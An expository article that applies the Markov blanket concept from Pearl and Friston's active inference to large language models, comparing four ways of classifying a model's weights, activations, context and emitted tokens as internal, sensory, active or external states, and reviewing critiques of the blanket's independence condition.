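# Markov blankets and language models: which parts are internal, sensory and active

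## What is a Markov blanket, and how does a language model generate text?

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side of it statistically independent of those on the other. The idea comes from statistics, where modellers use it to decide which variables they can ignore when estimating another. In active inference, a theory of living and thinking systems that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, the blanket separates a system from its surroundings. It has a sensory part, through which the world affects the system, and an active part, through which the system affects the world. *Cycles of Discourse, Speech Dysfluency, and Active Inference* (2026) defines active inference as fitting a model to sensory data both by improving one's beliefs about what caused the data and by acting on the world so that the data come to match one's predictions.

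A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It takes text as input, and the text it produces affects its next input. This resembles perceiving and acting closely enough to raise the question of which parts of the model would count as internal, sensory and active.

### Pearl's definition

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), a book about Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without loops. Each node stands for a variable, and each arrow from a "parent" to a "child" stands for a direct dependence, usually a causal one. A node's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children, and its children's other parents.

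A small network from Pearl's *Bayesian Networks* (2011) shows how this works. It has five variables: the season (x₁), whether it rains (x₂), whether the sprinkler is on (x₃), whether the pavement is wet (x₄) and whether it is slippery (x₅). The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, each of these influences the wetness, and the wetness influences the slipperiness. The joint probability of all five is then a product with one factor per variable, each variable depending only on its parents:

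P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₃ | x₁) P(x₄ | x₂, x₃) P(x₅ | x₄)

Take the sprinkler. Its parent is the season, its only child is the wetness, and the wetness has one other parent, the rain. Those three make up the blanket, and slipperiness falls outside it:

P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅) = P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, x₄)

This follows from the product because only two of its factors contain x₃, P(x₃ | x₁) and P(x₄ | x₂, x₃), and they involve only the sprinkler and its blanket. The factor for slipperiness is the same whether the sprinkler is on or off, so it cancels. Someone who already knows the season, whether it is raining and whether the pavement is wet learns nothing about the sprinkler from hearing that the pavement is slippery.

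A variable's Markov blanket includes its parents and children and, less obviously, its children's other parents. Suppose that in the dry season the sprinkler runs on half of all days, rain falls independently on one day in ten, and either one wets the pavement. Finding the pavement wet raises the probability that the sprinkler was on from 0.5 to about 0.91. Learning that it also rained lowers the probability back to 0.5, because the rain already explains the water. Rain therefore still carries information about the sprinkler after the season and the wetness are known, so the sprinkler's blanket must include it.

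It is easy to misstate which of a node's relatives belong in its Markov blanket. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with seven nodes, in which the blanket of node 5 contains every other node except node 1. It includes node 4 as one of the "parents' children". Under Pearl's rule, a node that is neither a parent nor a child of node 5 belongs in the blanket only if it shares a child with node 5, so sharing a parent is not enough.

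Course notes from the University of Edinburgh define a Markov blanket as the smallest set that makes a variable independent of all the others, while other writers allow any set that does this. The looser definition would allow slipperiness in the sprinkler's blanket, although it would be redundant. Under either definition, the blanket depends on the graph somebody has drawn, and a graph with other variables may give the sprinkler a different blanket.

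### Internal, sensory, active and external states

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, took over the notion and applied it to physical systems that change over time. If something remains distinct from its surroundings, the argument goes, then there must be states that separate its inside from its outside. Write μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket between them. The separation is then a statement of conditional independence, which Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2019), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, give as:

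p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Friston next divides the blanket into sensory states, s, which carry influence inwards, and active states, a, which carry it outwards. He distinguishes them by two rules: internal states do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states. The blanket also separates internal from external states, so neither directly influences the other.

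Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, express the scheme as four equations for how the states change, each listing what the rate of change may depend on. In words they come to this:

| Kind of state | May depend directly on | May not depend directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal (μ) | internal, sensory, active | external |
| Active (a) | internal, sensory, active | external |
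| Sensory (s) | external, sensory, active | internal |
| External (η) | external, sensory, active | internal |

The scheme forbids four influences and permits many others. Sensory states may act on external states, and active states may act on anything, including sensory and internal states. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019), a book-length statement of the theory, lists the same four forbidden influences and no others. Hipólito and colleagues add that a system keeps its blanket if it lacks some of the permitted influences, but loses it if it gains a forbidden one.

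Active states can act on internal states, which will matter for language models. Hipólito and colleagues give an example using the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the classic set of equations for how a nerve cell fires, as it applies to a laboratory experiment. The electrophysiologist running the experiment is the external state, the current they inject is the sensory state, the cell's ion channels are the internal states, and the voltage across its membrane is the active state. The channels open and close at rates that depend on the voltage, so the active state affects the internal states directly, rather than through the electrophysiologist.

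The standard example is a single cell, which in Friston's version is a bacillus, a rod-shaped bacterium. The chemistry inside the cell is internal and the surrounding fluid is external. The surface of the membrane is sensory, and the actin filaments beneath it are active. These filaments are protein fibres that give a cell its shape and help it move. A change in the fluid alters the surface, the surface alters the chemistry inside, the chemistry alters the filaments, and the filaments move the cell, which changes what surrounds it. Inside and outside constantly affect each other, but only through the blanket. Friston contrasts the cell with a candle flame, which on this account has no Markov blanket because the flow of gas from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once.

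A Markov blanket can be something other than a physical boundary such as a skin or membrane. Hipólito and colleagues place a neuron's blanket in its voltages and those of its neighbours, and they stress that "sensory" and "active" are only names for statistical constructs. *Answering Schrödinger's question*, another paper in this tradition, suggests that carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web could form the blanket of a province. This breadth allows us to ask about blankets in software, but it has also drawn the objection that a separating set in a model does not by itself establish a boundary in the world. The table describes influences and the formula above it describes probabilities, so getting from the table to the formula requires further assumptions.

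### Surprisal and variational free energy

The four-way division is part of the free energy principle, Friston's claim that systems which persist behind a Markov blanket can be described as minimising a bound on the surprise of their sensory states. Here, the surprise of an event, also called its surprisal, is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to it. In base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, so an event with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit and an event with probability one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* that a high value does not mean that anyone consciously experiences surprise.

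Surprisal is often impossible to compute directly, because finding the probability of a sensation requires summing over every combination of hidden causes that could have produced it. De Vries (2026) gives an example in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* of a small model with 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values. The sum has 10⁸⁰ terms, about as many as there are electrons in the universe.

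Variational free energy is a substitute that avoids the sum. It brings in a second probability distribution, q(η), which stands for the system's current beliefs about the external states and which the internal states encode. In the notation used above:

F = −log p(s, a) + D[ q(η) ‖ p(η | s, a) ]

The first term is the surprisal of the blanket states. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the beliefs q are from the correct conclusion about the external states given the blanket states. This divergence is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. Surprisal is hard to compute directly, but rearranging the formula gives the average of log [ q(η) / p(η, s, a) ] under the beliefs q, which requires only the joint probability of external and blanket states that the model supplies.

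A toy bacterium illustrates the two terms. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out active states. The bacterium's model assigns a probability of 3/4 to food being near. A receptor on its surface is on with probability 3/4 when food is near and 1/4 when it is not. Suppose the receptor is off, which has a probability of 0.375 under the model and so a surprisal of 1.42 bits. If the bacterium still believes food is near with probability 3/4, its free energy is 1.60 bits. Changing that probability to 1/2, as Bayes' rule prescribes, lowers free energy to 1.42 bits, and no further change of belief can lower it. If the bacterium then swims until the receptor switches on, surprisal falls to 0.68 bits, and so does the lowest free energy it can reach by changing its beliefs.

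Kirchhoff and colleagues use this division to distinguish perception from action. Perception changes the internal states, which can only reduce the divergence, while action changes the active states, which can alter the surprisal. The main appeal of active inference is that one quantity covers both, and this is partly why a machine trained to predict interests people in the field.

De Vries lists two assumptions that the principle needs besides a blanket. The system and its environment must follow an equation of motion with random noise, and there must be a steady state, meaning that the probability of finding the whole in any given condition no longer changes with time. Even then, de Vries notes, the equations do not require anyone to interpret internal states as beliefs. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) likewise presents the principle as a modelling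 method rather than a claim about what things really are. The theory requires only that the bacterium behave as if it held beliefs about food.

### How a language model produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They generate text autoregressively, meaning that each new token depends on the tokens before it. The tokens the model can use to compute the next one are its context.

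Suppose the context is "The pavement is". Software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it, and a further operation transforms the result at each position separately. All the numbers computed along the way are activations. At the last position the network turns its final activations into one score per vocabulary entry, zᵢ for entry i, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

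P(next token = i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called temperature. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift more of the probability to the most likely tokens. In the example, "wet" might get 1/2, "dry" 1/4, "slippery" 1/8, and all other tokens in the vocabulary together the remaining 1/8.

The network's computation ends here, before a word is chosen. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model's output as the whole distribution, "a measure, not a point", and treats picking one token from it as a separate decision problem. Usually a short piece of ordinary code picks a token at random according to the probabilities, though it can also take the most likely token every time. Suppose it picks "slippery", which had a surprisal of 3 bits. The code appends that token to the context, which now reads "The pavement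 is slippery", and the network computes a new distribution for the next token. The loop repeats until the code picks a token that signals the end or the surrounding program stops it.

Only the drawn token goes into the text. The text contains no record that "wet" was four times as likely as "slippery". The next step starts from a context in which the pavement is slippery, just as it would if a person had typed the word.

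The context has a maximum length of L tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* shows that generation is therefore a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends on its past only through its present state, if the state is the whole window of the last L tokens and not just the latest token. A Markov chain and a Markov blanket are different things, but they are similar in that, given the full window, future tokens are independent of those that have dropped out of it.

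The network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, stay fixed while the model generates text. Training determined their values, mostly by repeatedly adjusting them to lower the average surprisal of the next token in a vast collection of text. In ordinary use, nothing a user writes changes them. If a model uses a name from ten sentences ago, it can do so because the name is still in the context.

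### The key-value cache and the role markers

To avoid wasted computation, systems in practice don't reprocess the entire context for each new token. In every attention layer, each position produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the new token's query with the keys of earlier positions to determine how much to take from each of their values. The computation at each position doesn't depend on later tokens, so the keys and values of old tokens stay the same when a new one arrives. The system stores them in a key-value cache and runs only the newest token through the network at each step.

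Physically, the cache looks a lot like a changing internal state. It sits in the machine's memory, grows with every token, and carries the earlier text into the current computation. But the tokens and the weights determine everything in it. If the cache is deleted, running the same tokens through the same weights reproduces the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. Nobody can rebuild a bacterium's internal chemistry this way from a record of what touched its surface and how it moved.

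A base model, trained only to predict text, continues whatever document it is given. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant or agent and teaches it to work with a transcript divided into turns. Special tokens called role markers show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant, or a tool such as a search engine. The developer's instructions often have their own role.

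When a user sends a message, the surrounding program writes it into the transcript after a user marker, adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and starts the loop. To use a tool, such as search or email, the model emits a request in an agreed format. The program recognises the request, halts generation, runs the tool, writes the result into the transcript after a tool marker, and restarts the loop. The transcript therefore contains both received tokens, which someone or something else wrote, and emitted tokens, which were sampled from the model's output.

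The model receives all of this as a single sequence. The markers are also tokens with embeddings, and the usual design has no separate channel that certifies who wrote what. If a program places text that the model never produced after an assistant marker, the network processes it exactly as if the model had generated those tokens. Any effect a marker has on this processing comes from what the model learned in training.

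### Where the comparison becomes difficult

Text generation resembles active inference in that output affects later input, a model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and surprisal measures how well the model predicts. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) makes the comparison from the biological side, noting that an organism has to predict its future sensations in much the same way as language models predict text. It adds that a language model bases its predictions on the preceding text and the statistics of language, whereas an organism must also predict sensations of the kind it has in its steady state, roughly those that go with staying alive.

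The parts of a language model are hard to label because its output becomes part of its input. When a bacterium moves, the movement is an active state and the resulting change in chemistry at its surface is a sensory state. When a language model emits the token "slippery", that same token is part of its input at the next step, and nothing in the outside world has to happen in between. The user's words and the search results are in the same sequence and format. If the whole context counts as sensory, the model's own computation writes to it, so internal states seem to influence sensory ones. If the whole context counts as active, users and tools write to it, so external states seem to influence active ones. The scheme allows neither. Processing its own output would not break these rules by itself, since active states may influence internal states. But the scheme does not obviously provide for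 a single place that holds words from both sources, and the rival divisions of a language model differ mainly in how they classify that place.

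## Which parts of a language model count as internal, sensory and active?

There are at least four ways to divide a language model into internal, sensory, active and external states. They differ mostly in where they place the context, which contains both the model's words and everyone else's. The boundary partition puts the context on the blanket and splits it by author. The outside partition makes it part of the world, and the inside partition makes it part of the model. The training partition leaves the context out and is based on what shaped the weights and what effects the finished model's output has. These names are this reference's own, as are the checks below against the influence rules of active inference.

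| Partition | Internal | Sensory | Active | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | activations | received tokens | emitted tokens | users, tools, the rest of the world |
| Outside | activations | the context as read at this step | the one token sampled at this step | the stored context, and whoever else writes to it |
| Inside | context and activations | newly arriving tokens | tokens sent out to a user or tool | users, tools, the rest of the world |
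| Training | weights | training text | output of the deployed model | the people, texts and software that the output reaches |

The weights appear only in the last row because the boundary, outside and inside partitions describe a single run, during which the weights do not change. During a run, the weights are part of the law that determines how the states change, rather than states themselves. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) make a similar separation for physical systems in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. They assume that the law of motion stays constant over a short period and that parameters are learned slowly over a longer one. The training partition covers that longer period.

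We check a partition by finding what sets each kind of state and looking for four forbidden direct influences. The two influence rules forbid internal states from directly influencing sensory states and external states from directly influencing active states. Internal and external states also must not directly influence each other. A partition that passes may still not be a Markov blanket, because the check only shows whether the labels "sensory" and "active" fit. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) concede to their critics that limits on influence do not in general imply conditional independence, or vice versa.

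### A multiplication with a calculator

Suppose a user asks an assistant for 17 × 23. The surrounding program writes the question into the transcript and opens the assistant's turn. The model first emits its reasoning, that 17 × 20 is 340 and a calculator should confirm the rest, and then emits a request to the calculator. Generation stops while the program runs the calculator and writes the result, 391, into the transcript. The model then emits its answer, "17 × 23 = 391", and a token that ends the turn.

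| Part of the transcript | Boundary | Outside | Inside | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | sensory | external in storage, sensory when read | sensory on arrival, then internal | external |
| The reasoning | active | active when sampled, then external, and sensory when read | internal | active |
| The calculator request | active | as for the reasoning | active, with a copy that stays internal | active |
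| The calculator's 391 | sensory | as for the question | sensory on arrival, then internal | external |
| The answer | active | as for the reasoning | active, with a copy that stays internal | active |

The number 391 occurs twice, once in the calculator's output and once in the model's answer. Both occurrences consist of the same vocabulary entries with the same embeddings. Under the boundary partition, the first is still sensory and the second active, because tokens are classified by where they came from. Under the outside partition, both have the same status once they are in the transcript.

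The row for reasoning is the most disputed. Reasoning counts as an action under the boundary partition and as a private state under the inside partition. Under the outside partition, it is a series of small changes to the world, each of which the model then observes.

### The boundary partition

The active inference researcher Alec Tschantz has suggested a simpler arrangement that doesn't sort tokens into sensory and active. The interface between model and world is the whole token space, a grid of context positions, each filled by a vocabulary entry. The model both observes this grid and acts on it, and the environment is whatever else writes to it, such as a user. Tschantz cautions that a language model directly changes what it observes, whereas in the usual loop of action and perception, an action changes the environment, which then supplies a new observation. A model that asks its user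 a question is an exception, since the user then supplies the observation.

When the model emits "340", that token goes directly onto the grid, next to the user's question. A grid that is all sensory or all active therefore breaks one of the two influence rules, and a grid that is both at once breaks both. The grid could still be an undivided blanket, because these rules concern only how to split a blanket into sensory and active parts.

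Splitting the grid by author gets rid of the conflict. In the example, three dependencies do all the work:

activations = f(received tokens, emitted tokens)

next emitted token ~ P(token | activations)

next received token = g(the world, the tokens so far)

Here f is the network with its fixed weights, P is the distribution it computes, and g stands for whatever users and tools do. Activations determine only the emitted tokens, and the world determines only the received ones. Activations also depend on emitted tokens, which is allowed because active states may influence internal states. When the network processes "340" while producing the calculator request, the token influences the activations in the same way that a nerve cell's voltage influences its own ion channels. A model's rereading of its own words therefore need not count as sensation. In the path-integral paper, Friston and colleagues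 call anything with a Markov blanket a "particle", and they call it an "ordinary" particle if its active states directly influence its internal states.

Another way to repair Tschantz's version is to treat the token as active when it is sampled and the copy left in the context as sensory. This also obeys the influence rules, because active states may influence sensory states, and it means the model does sense its own reasoning. Since the rules allow both treatments of "340", choosing between them takes some further reason, such as evidence that a model handles its own words differently from other people's.

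The sampling code, which turns the probabilities into a token, also has to be classified. In Friston and colleagues' equations, each kind of state has its own independent random disturbance, and the random draw can be treated as the disturbance to the active states. One could instead count the sampler as part of the outside world. The model's action would then be the list of probabilities, and every token in the context would be sensory, including those that most people would say the model wrote. That version also passes the check, though users seldom see the probabilities that it counts as the model's actions.

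So far, role markers have shown where tokens came from. The model emitted everything in the assistant's turn except the opening marker, which the program writes, and the rest came from elsewhere. But developers can write text that is marked as the assistant's. Anthropic's *working with messages*, a developer guide for its Claude models, explains that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude and that developers can supply "synthetic" ones. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a technical reference, also describes prefill, in which the developer writes the beginning of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. Some models do not support prefill.

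Suppose a developer prefills the reply with "17 × 23 is 401, because". If everything in the assistant's turn is active, an external party has directly set an active state, which breaks the rule that external states can't directly influence active ones. If we instead classify tokens by who wrote them, the prefilled words are sensory because the model received them, and the rule holds. But then nobody can recover the partition from the transcript alone, because it depends on a record of who wrote what, which the network does not receive.

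Authorship is harder to determine because of how conversations are sent to the model. Anthropic's guide calls its interface stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the entire conversation again with every request. In the example, the exchange with Anthropic's servers ends after the model emits "340" and the calculator request. The program runs the calculator and sends everything back, with the result in a message that has the user's role. The network now processes a copy of "340" supplied by an outside program, which could have changed it to "350". On a strict reading, then, the model's earlier words are active states only until the exchange ends, and they come back as sensory states. Anthropic also offers a setting under which its own server keeps the conversation, so a strict reader would have to label the same "340" differently depending on a setting that doesn't affect the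 arithmetic. It seems more sensible to treat faithful copying as part of the machinery, and to call an emitted token received only if somebody has altered it.

### The outside partition

The outside partition doesn't need to know who wrote anything. It treats the stored context as a piece of the world that the model reads and adds to, one token at a time. Writing c for the stored context and ⊕ for adding a token at the end, a single step runs as follows:

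s = c (the network reads the context)

μ = f(s) (it computes activations)

a ~ P(token | μ) (one token is the outcome)

c′ = c ⊕ a (the token joins the stored context)

Suppose the context ends with "17 × 20 is". The stored text is an external state, and it becomes a sensory state when the network reads it. The network then computes its activations, which are internal states, and outputs "340", which is the active state. This output is added to the context as one token, so at the next step it is as much a part of the environment as the user's question.

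This partition satisfies both influence rules and is the most robust of the four under them. Activations affect what the network reads only through the sampled token and the stored context, and the context affects the sampled token only through what the network reads and the activations. A developer can prefill the context, and a program can delete or rewrite any of it, without breaking the rules, because the context and whatever edits it are both part of the external world.

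On the outside partition, a language model also resembles what Friston and colleagues call a "strange" particle in active inference, one whose active states influence its internal states only indirectly, through what it senses. Such a particle can be described as inferring its own actions along with the rest of the world, because its internal states have no other access to them. Similarly, anything a language model infers about having written "340" must come from the context. The match is incomplete, because the definition also requires random disturbances to the particle's own states to be negligible. A model that samples its tokens at an ordinary temperature does not meet that requirement, although one that always takes the most likely token comes closer.

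*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that treats a long prompt as part of an external environment, for reasons unrelated to Markov blankets. The model writes code to inspect the prompt and break it up, then calls itself on the pieces, rather than taking in the whole prompt at once. The system handled inputs more than ten times longer than the underlying model's context could hold. This makes it natural to call stored text an environment when it lies beyond the context window. It is weaker support for the outside partition, which also counts text inside the window as environment, because any snippet the system opens still has to enter some model's context before a network can process it.

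Friston describes external states as hidden from internal states, which receive information about them only through the blanket. A bacterium's receptor, for example, carries only a little information about the surrounding fluid. The outside partition fits this description awkwardly, because its sensory state is a complete copy of the context, so the context is not hidden even though it counts as external. The user's purpose in asking and the workings of the calculator do remain hidden, and they are presumably what a model would have to infer. Someone who thinks only hidden states should count as external will want to move the context to the blanket or into the model.

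### The inside partition

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, give the best case for moving it into the model. Their subject is reasoning tokens, the text that a model emits before its final answer, and they describe these tokens as the state of a computation that happens to be stored in words. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory is wiped. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, so anything worth keeping has to go on the board. In symbols, with M for the model and Sₖ for the tokens after k steps:

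Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Only the tokens, Sₖ, carry information from one step to the next, since the key-value cache just saves recomputation. Levy and colleagues point out that people use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, whereas a language model has no memory between steps except the tokens. If that is right, leaving the tokens out of the internal states would make those states start afresh at every token.

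The formula does not establish whether S is internal or part of the environment. It combines the outside partition's four steps into one and would look the same in either case. It also starts from the user's input, S₀, so the "state" contains words the model never wrote. The inside partition accounts for this by treating input as sensory when it arrives and as part of the system's memory afterwards. This applies to both the question about 17 × 23 and the calculator's answer, 391.

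Active states are also hard to identify, because the same mechanism produces the reasoning and the answer one token at a time. The network's operation therefore doesn't make "340" internal and the final "391" active. Levy and colleagues offer training as a basis for the distinction. Training shapes the answer to be read by people or other software as the solution, while the reasoning only has to help produce it, especially where training rewards the final answer alone. The model may not even use the reasoning text according to its ordinary meaning. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back. Its notes would look wrong to anyone else but would still work for the program, which makes them more like internal states than active ones.

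Sensory and active states satisfy the influence rules, because the model does not write the newly arriving tokens and the world does not write the outgoing ones. A prefilled "401" is a new arrival, so it is sensory at first and internal afterwards. The problem is that internal and external states also influence each other directly.

Some products display the reasoning as the model generates it. If the user reads "340" in the reasoning and stops the run, an internal state has affected an external one without passing through the blanket. Counting any displayed token as active would fix this, but the same reasoning would then be internal when the display is off and active when it is on, although the model's computation is identical.

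Outside programs can also remove text from the context. The software package vLLM, which developers use to run language models, includes a function that deletes reasoning from earlier turns once the model has given a final answer. The models it serves this way are designed for this deletion. If the user then asks for 17 × 24, the model can no longer build on the "340" in its earlier reasoning, though it still has the earlier question and answer. Anthropic offers a related operation, compaction, which replaces a conversation with a summary, and a setting for clearing old tool results. A summary arrives as new text, which one could call sensory. But a deletion changes the internal state without adding any token, so it breaks the rule that external states may not directly influence internal ones.

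One can keep the inside partition by counting the software that prunes the context as part of the system, along with the network. Pruning is then one internal state acting on another, like forgetting. That seems reasonable for a fixed function such as vLLM's, but less so for a developer who opens the transcript and removes a sentence by hand. Hipólito and colleagues point out that a blanket does not survive an added forbidden influence, so one such edit is enough to break it. The inside partition is most defensible for a run that nobody interrupts or edits, such as the reasoning between the question and the calculator request.

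### The training partition

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) comes closest to assigning the parts of a language model to these categories, because it starts from active inference. It says that a model's outputs could be understood as the "action states" of a Markov blanket. The sensory states, in its account, are pieces of internet text that end up in a training set. The paper calls every token in a conversation a "micro-action" and lists ways in which these actions affect the world. People publish generated text on web pages, carry out plans that a model gave them, feed its output to other software, or pick up an idea from it and pass it on. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) had earlier described the perceptual side in a table of equivalent terms, which translates "next token in training data" as "sensory input".

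On this view, perception is training, in which prediction errors on text change the weights. In the multiplication example, the reasoning, the calculator request and the answer are now all active. The user's question and the calculator's 391 are external, because they are neither training text nor output. If the developer later trains a new version on the conversation, the entire transcript becomes sensory, perhaps months after the user got the answer. Whether the model perceives the effects of its actions before then is a separate question.

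The partitions also differ in what the system is. On the boundary partition, each run has its own blanket, so a thousand simultaneous conversations are a thousand systems. On the training partition, the same set of weights is behind all of those conversations. *Predictive Minds* adds that a model can perceive the results of its own actions only if successive models are similar enough to identify with one another. What acts and perceives would then be a line of models rather than any single one.

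The rule that internal states do not directly influence sensory ones still holds. The weights produce output, which may later enter training text through the outside world. If a developer trains a model on its own output or another model's, the output reaches the training text more directly. An active state then influences a sensory one, which the rules permit. The same string is output when the model generates it and input when it later alters the weights.

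The other rule, that external states do not directly influence active ones, fails on the first line of the example. The model's weights and training text are the same whether the user asks for 17 × 23 or 17 × 24, so the answers differ because the questions do. If the question is external, it has influenced an active state without going through the weights or any sensory state. This happens in every conversation, whereas the boundary partition has a problem only when a developer writes in the assistant's turn.

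Counting prompts as sensory, and not only training text, would repair the classification. The essay *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, which applies the free energy principle to neural networks, already does this. It describes a network's inputs as "whatever training and input data it gets", along with the loss, which measures the network's errors in training. Kulveit and colleagues move in this direction when they write that the output of a model in use becomes part of its own "sensory" state, which must then include more than training text.

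With that change, the training partition has two kinds of sensory state. Training text has a lasting effect because it changes the weights, while a prompt changes only the activations and output of a single run. This is compatible with active inference, which often treats learning and perception as versions of one process at different speeds. But anyone who adopts the training partition must now include activations among the fast internal states and also classify the tokens of the current conversation. In a single run of 17 × 23, for example, they still have to decide whether the "340" in the context is an action, a memory or part of the world.

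## Does the independence that defines a Markov blanket hold for a language model?

In a Markov blanket, the states must obey the influence rules, and the internal states must also carry no information about external states beyond what the blanket states carry. Whether a language model meets this second requirement depends on which states we take as known. The same-time condition includes only the present sensory and active states, while the whole-history condition also includes all earlier ones and the initial internal and external states. A language model with fixed weights meets the whole-history condition almost trivially, but it meets the same-time condition only under some partitions.

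### Present states and whole histories

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue that we rarely have reason to expect the same-time condition to hold in a loop of sensing and acting, and often have reason to expect it to fail. They add that the whole-history condition does hold under mild assumptions. For example, suppose someone memorises a phone number from a page and looks away. The number is now both in the person's memory and on the page, but nothing the person currently sees or does reveals it. If it is a random seven-digit number, inside and outside share about 23 bits that the present sensory and active states do not account for. But the person's sensory history includes reading the page, so anyone with a record of that history already has the number and would learn nothing more about the page by inspecting the person's memory. This is true even if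 the person misremembers a digit, because the mistake gives no information about what is printed.

Unrolling the loop in time shows why this holds in general. Pearl's networks have no loops, so a cycle in which the world affects the senses and actions affect the world does not fit into one. The cycle does fit once each kind of state appears separately at every moment, with arrows that run only forwards in time. If we apply the permitted influences of the four-way scheme at each step, and write b for the sensory and active states together, the probability of an entire run is a product:

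P(run) = P(start) × ∏ₜ P(ηₜ₊₁ | ηₜ, bₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | ηₜ, bₜ) × ∏ₜ P(μₜ₊₁ | μₜ, bₜ) P(aₜ₊₁ | μₜ, bₜ)

The factors for η and s contain no internal states, and the factors for μ and a contain no external ones. Once we know the whole path of b and the starting states, the expression is one function of the external path times one function of the internal path, so the two paths are independent. If we know only the latest b, we have to sum the product over every blanket history that could have led to it. In one of those histories both the page and the memory contain 555-0137, and in another both contain 555-0162, so the sum no longer factors this way.

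The argument assumes that the inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket, and that the random disturbances on the two sides are independent. Both assumptions are easier to check for a computer program than for an animal.

### The dispute over the same-time condition

The traditional form of the free energy principle requires the same-time condition to hold in a steady state, when the system's probabilities no longer change. Early texts on the principle assumed that the influence rules were enough to guarantee this.

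Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, tested that step on linear systems, in which each variable changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of all the variables plus random noise. In the steady state, the variables follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The weights form a matrix of direct influences, while the inverse of the covariance matrix has a zero wherever two variables are independent given all the others. Biehl and colleagues found one system with the required zeros among its influences but not in its inverse covariance, and another with the reverse, so obeying the influence rules and having a blanket are separate properties, and neither implies the other.

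Some later statements of the principle added an assumption that rules out certain circulating flows between groups of states. Biehl and colleagues showed that this assumption, combined with the influence rules, prevents sensory states from acting directly on internal states and active states from acting directly on external ones. The four kinds of state then form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, and Biehl and colleagues doubt that the names "sensory" and "active" are still meaningful.

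In their reply, Friston and colleagues treat the chain as a special case and find it in their bacillus, where the membrane's surface shields the filaments beneath it from the fluid. On the main point, they answer that the principle applies only to systems where both the influence rules and the independence hold, and that the remaining task is to identify those systems. This preserves the principle but narrows its scope, since the influence rules alone no longer bring a system under it.

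How many systems satisfy both is the subject of Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*. They examined linear systems with weak couplings and expanded the inverse covariance as a series in the strength of those couplings. To first order, the blanket holds. At second order, for noise of unit strength, the entry that links outside and inside is

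−¼ [ C(η←s) C(μ←s) + C(η←a) C(μ←a) ]

where C(η←s) is the strength with which sensory states act on external ones, and likewise for the rest. This is zero only if the two terms cancel by coincidence or the system lacks some of the permitted influences. A one-way circle from the world to the senses, the interior, the actions and back to the world does lack them, but its blanket generally fails too once the couplings are stronger. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the principle's requirements hold only in a very narrow range of parameters, and that the systems in this range have symmetries one would not expect of a living thing.

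The size of the failure matters as well as its frequency. If every coupling in the formula is 0.1, the entry is −0.005, which leaves a correlation of about half a per cent between inside and outside, small enough to count as a blanket for most purposes. The correlation is this small because the couplings are weak and the effect of the past on every variable in these systems decays quickly. In a language model, the effect of a memorised phone number or a token in the context does not decay like that.

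Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, moved on to nonlinear systems and measured the failure directly. Their measure is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that inspecting the inside reveals about the outside to someone who already knows the blanket:

I(μ; η | b) = average of log₂ [ p(μ, η | b) / ( p(μ | b) p(η | b) ) ]

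Aguilera and colleagues tested systems for a Markov blanket using a measure that is zero exactly when the blanket holds. One of these was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, sets of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. Friston and co-workers had earlier reported a blanket for this pair after approximating its steady state with a Gaussian. Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories without the approximation and found no blanket.

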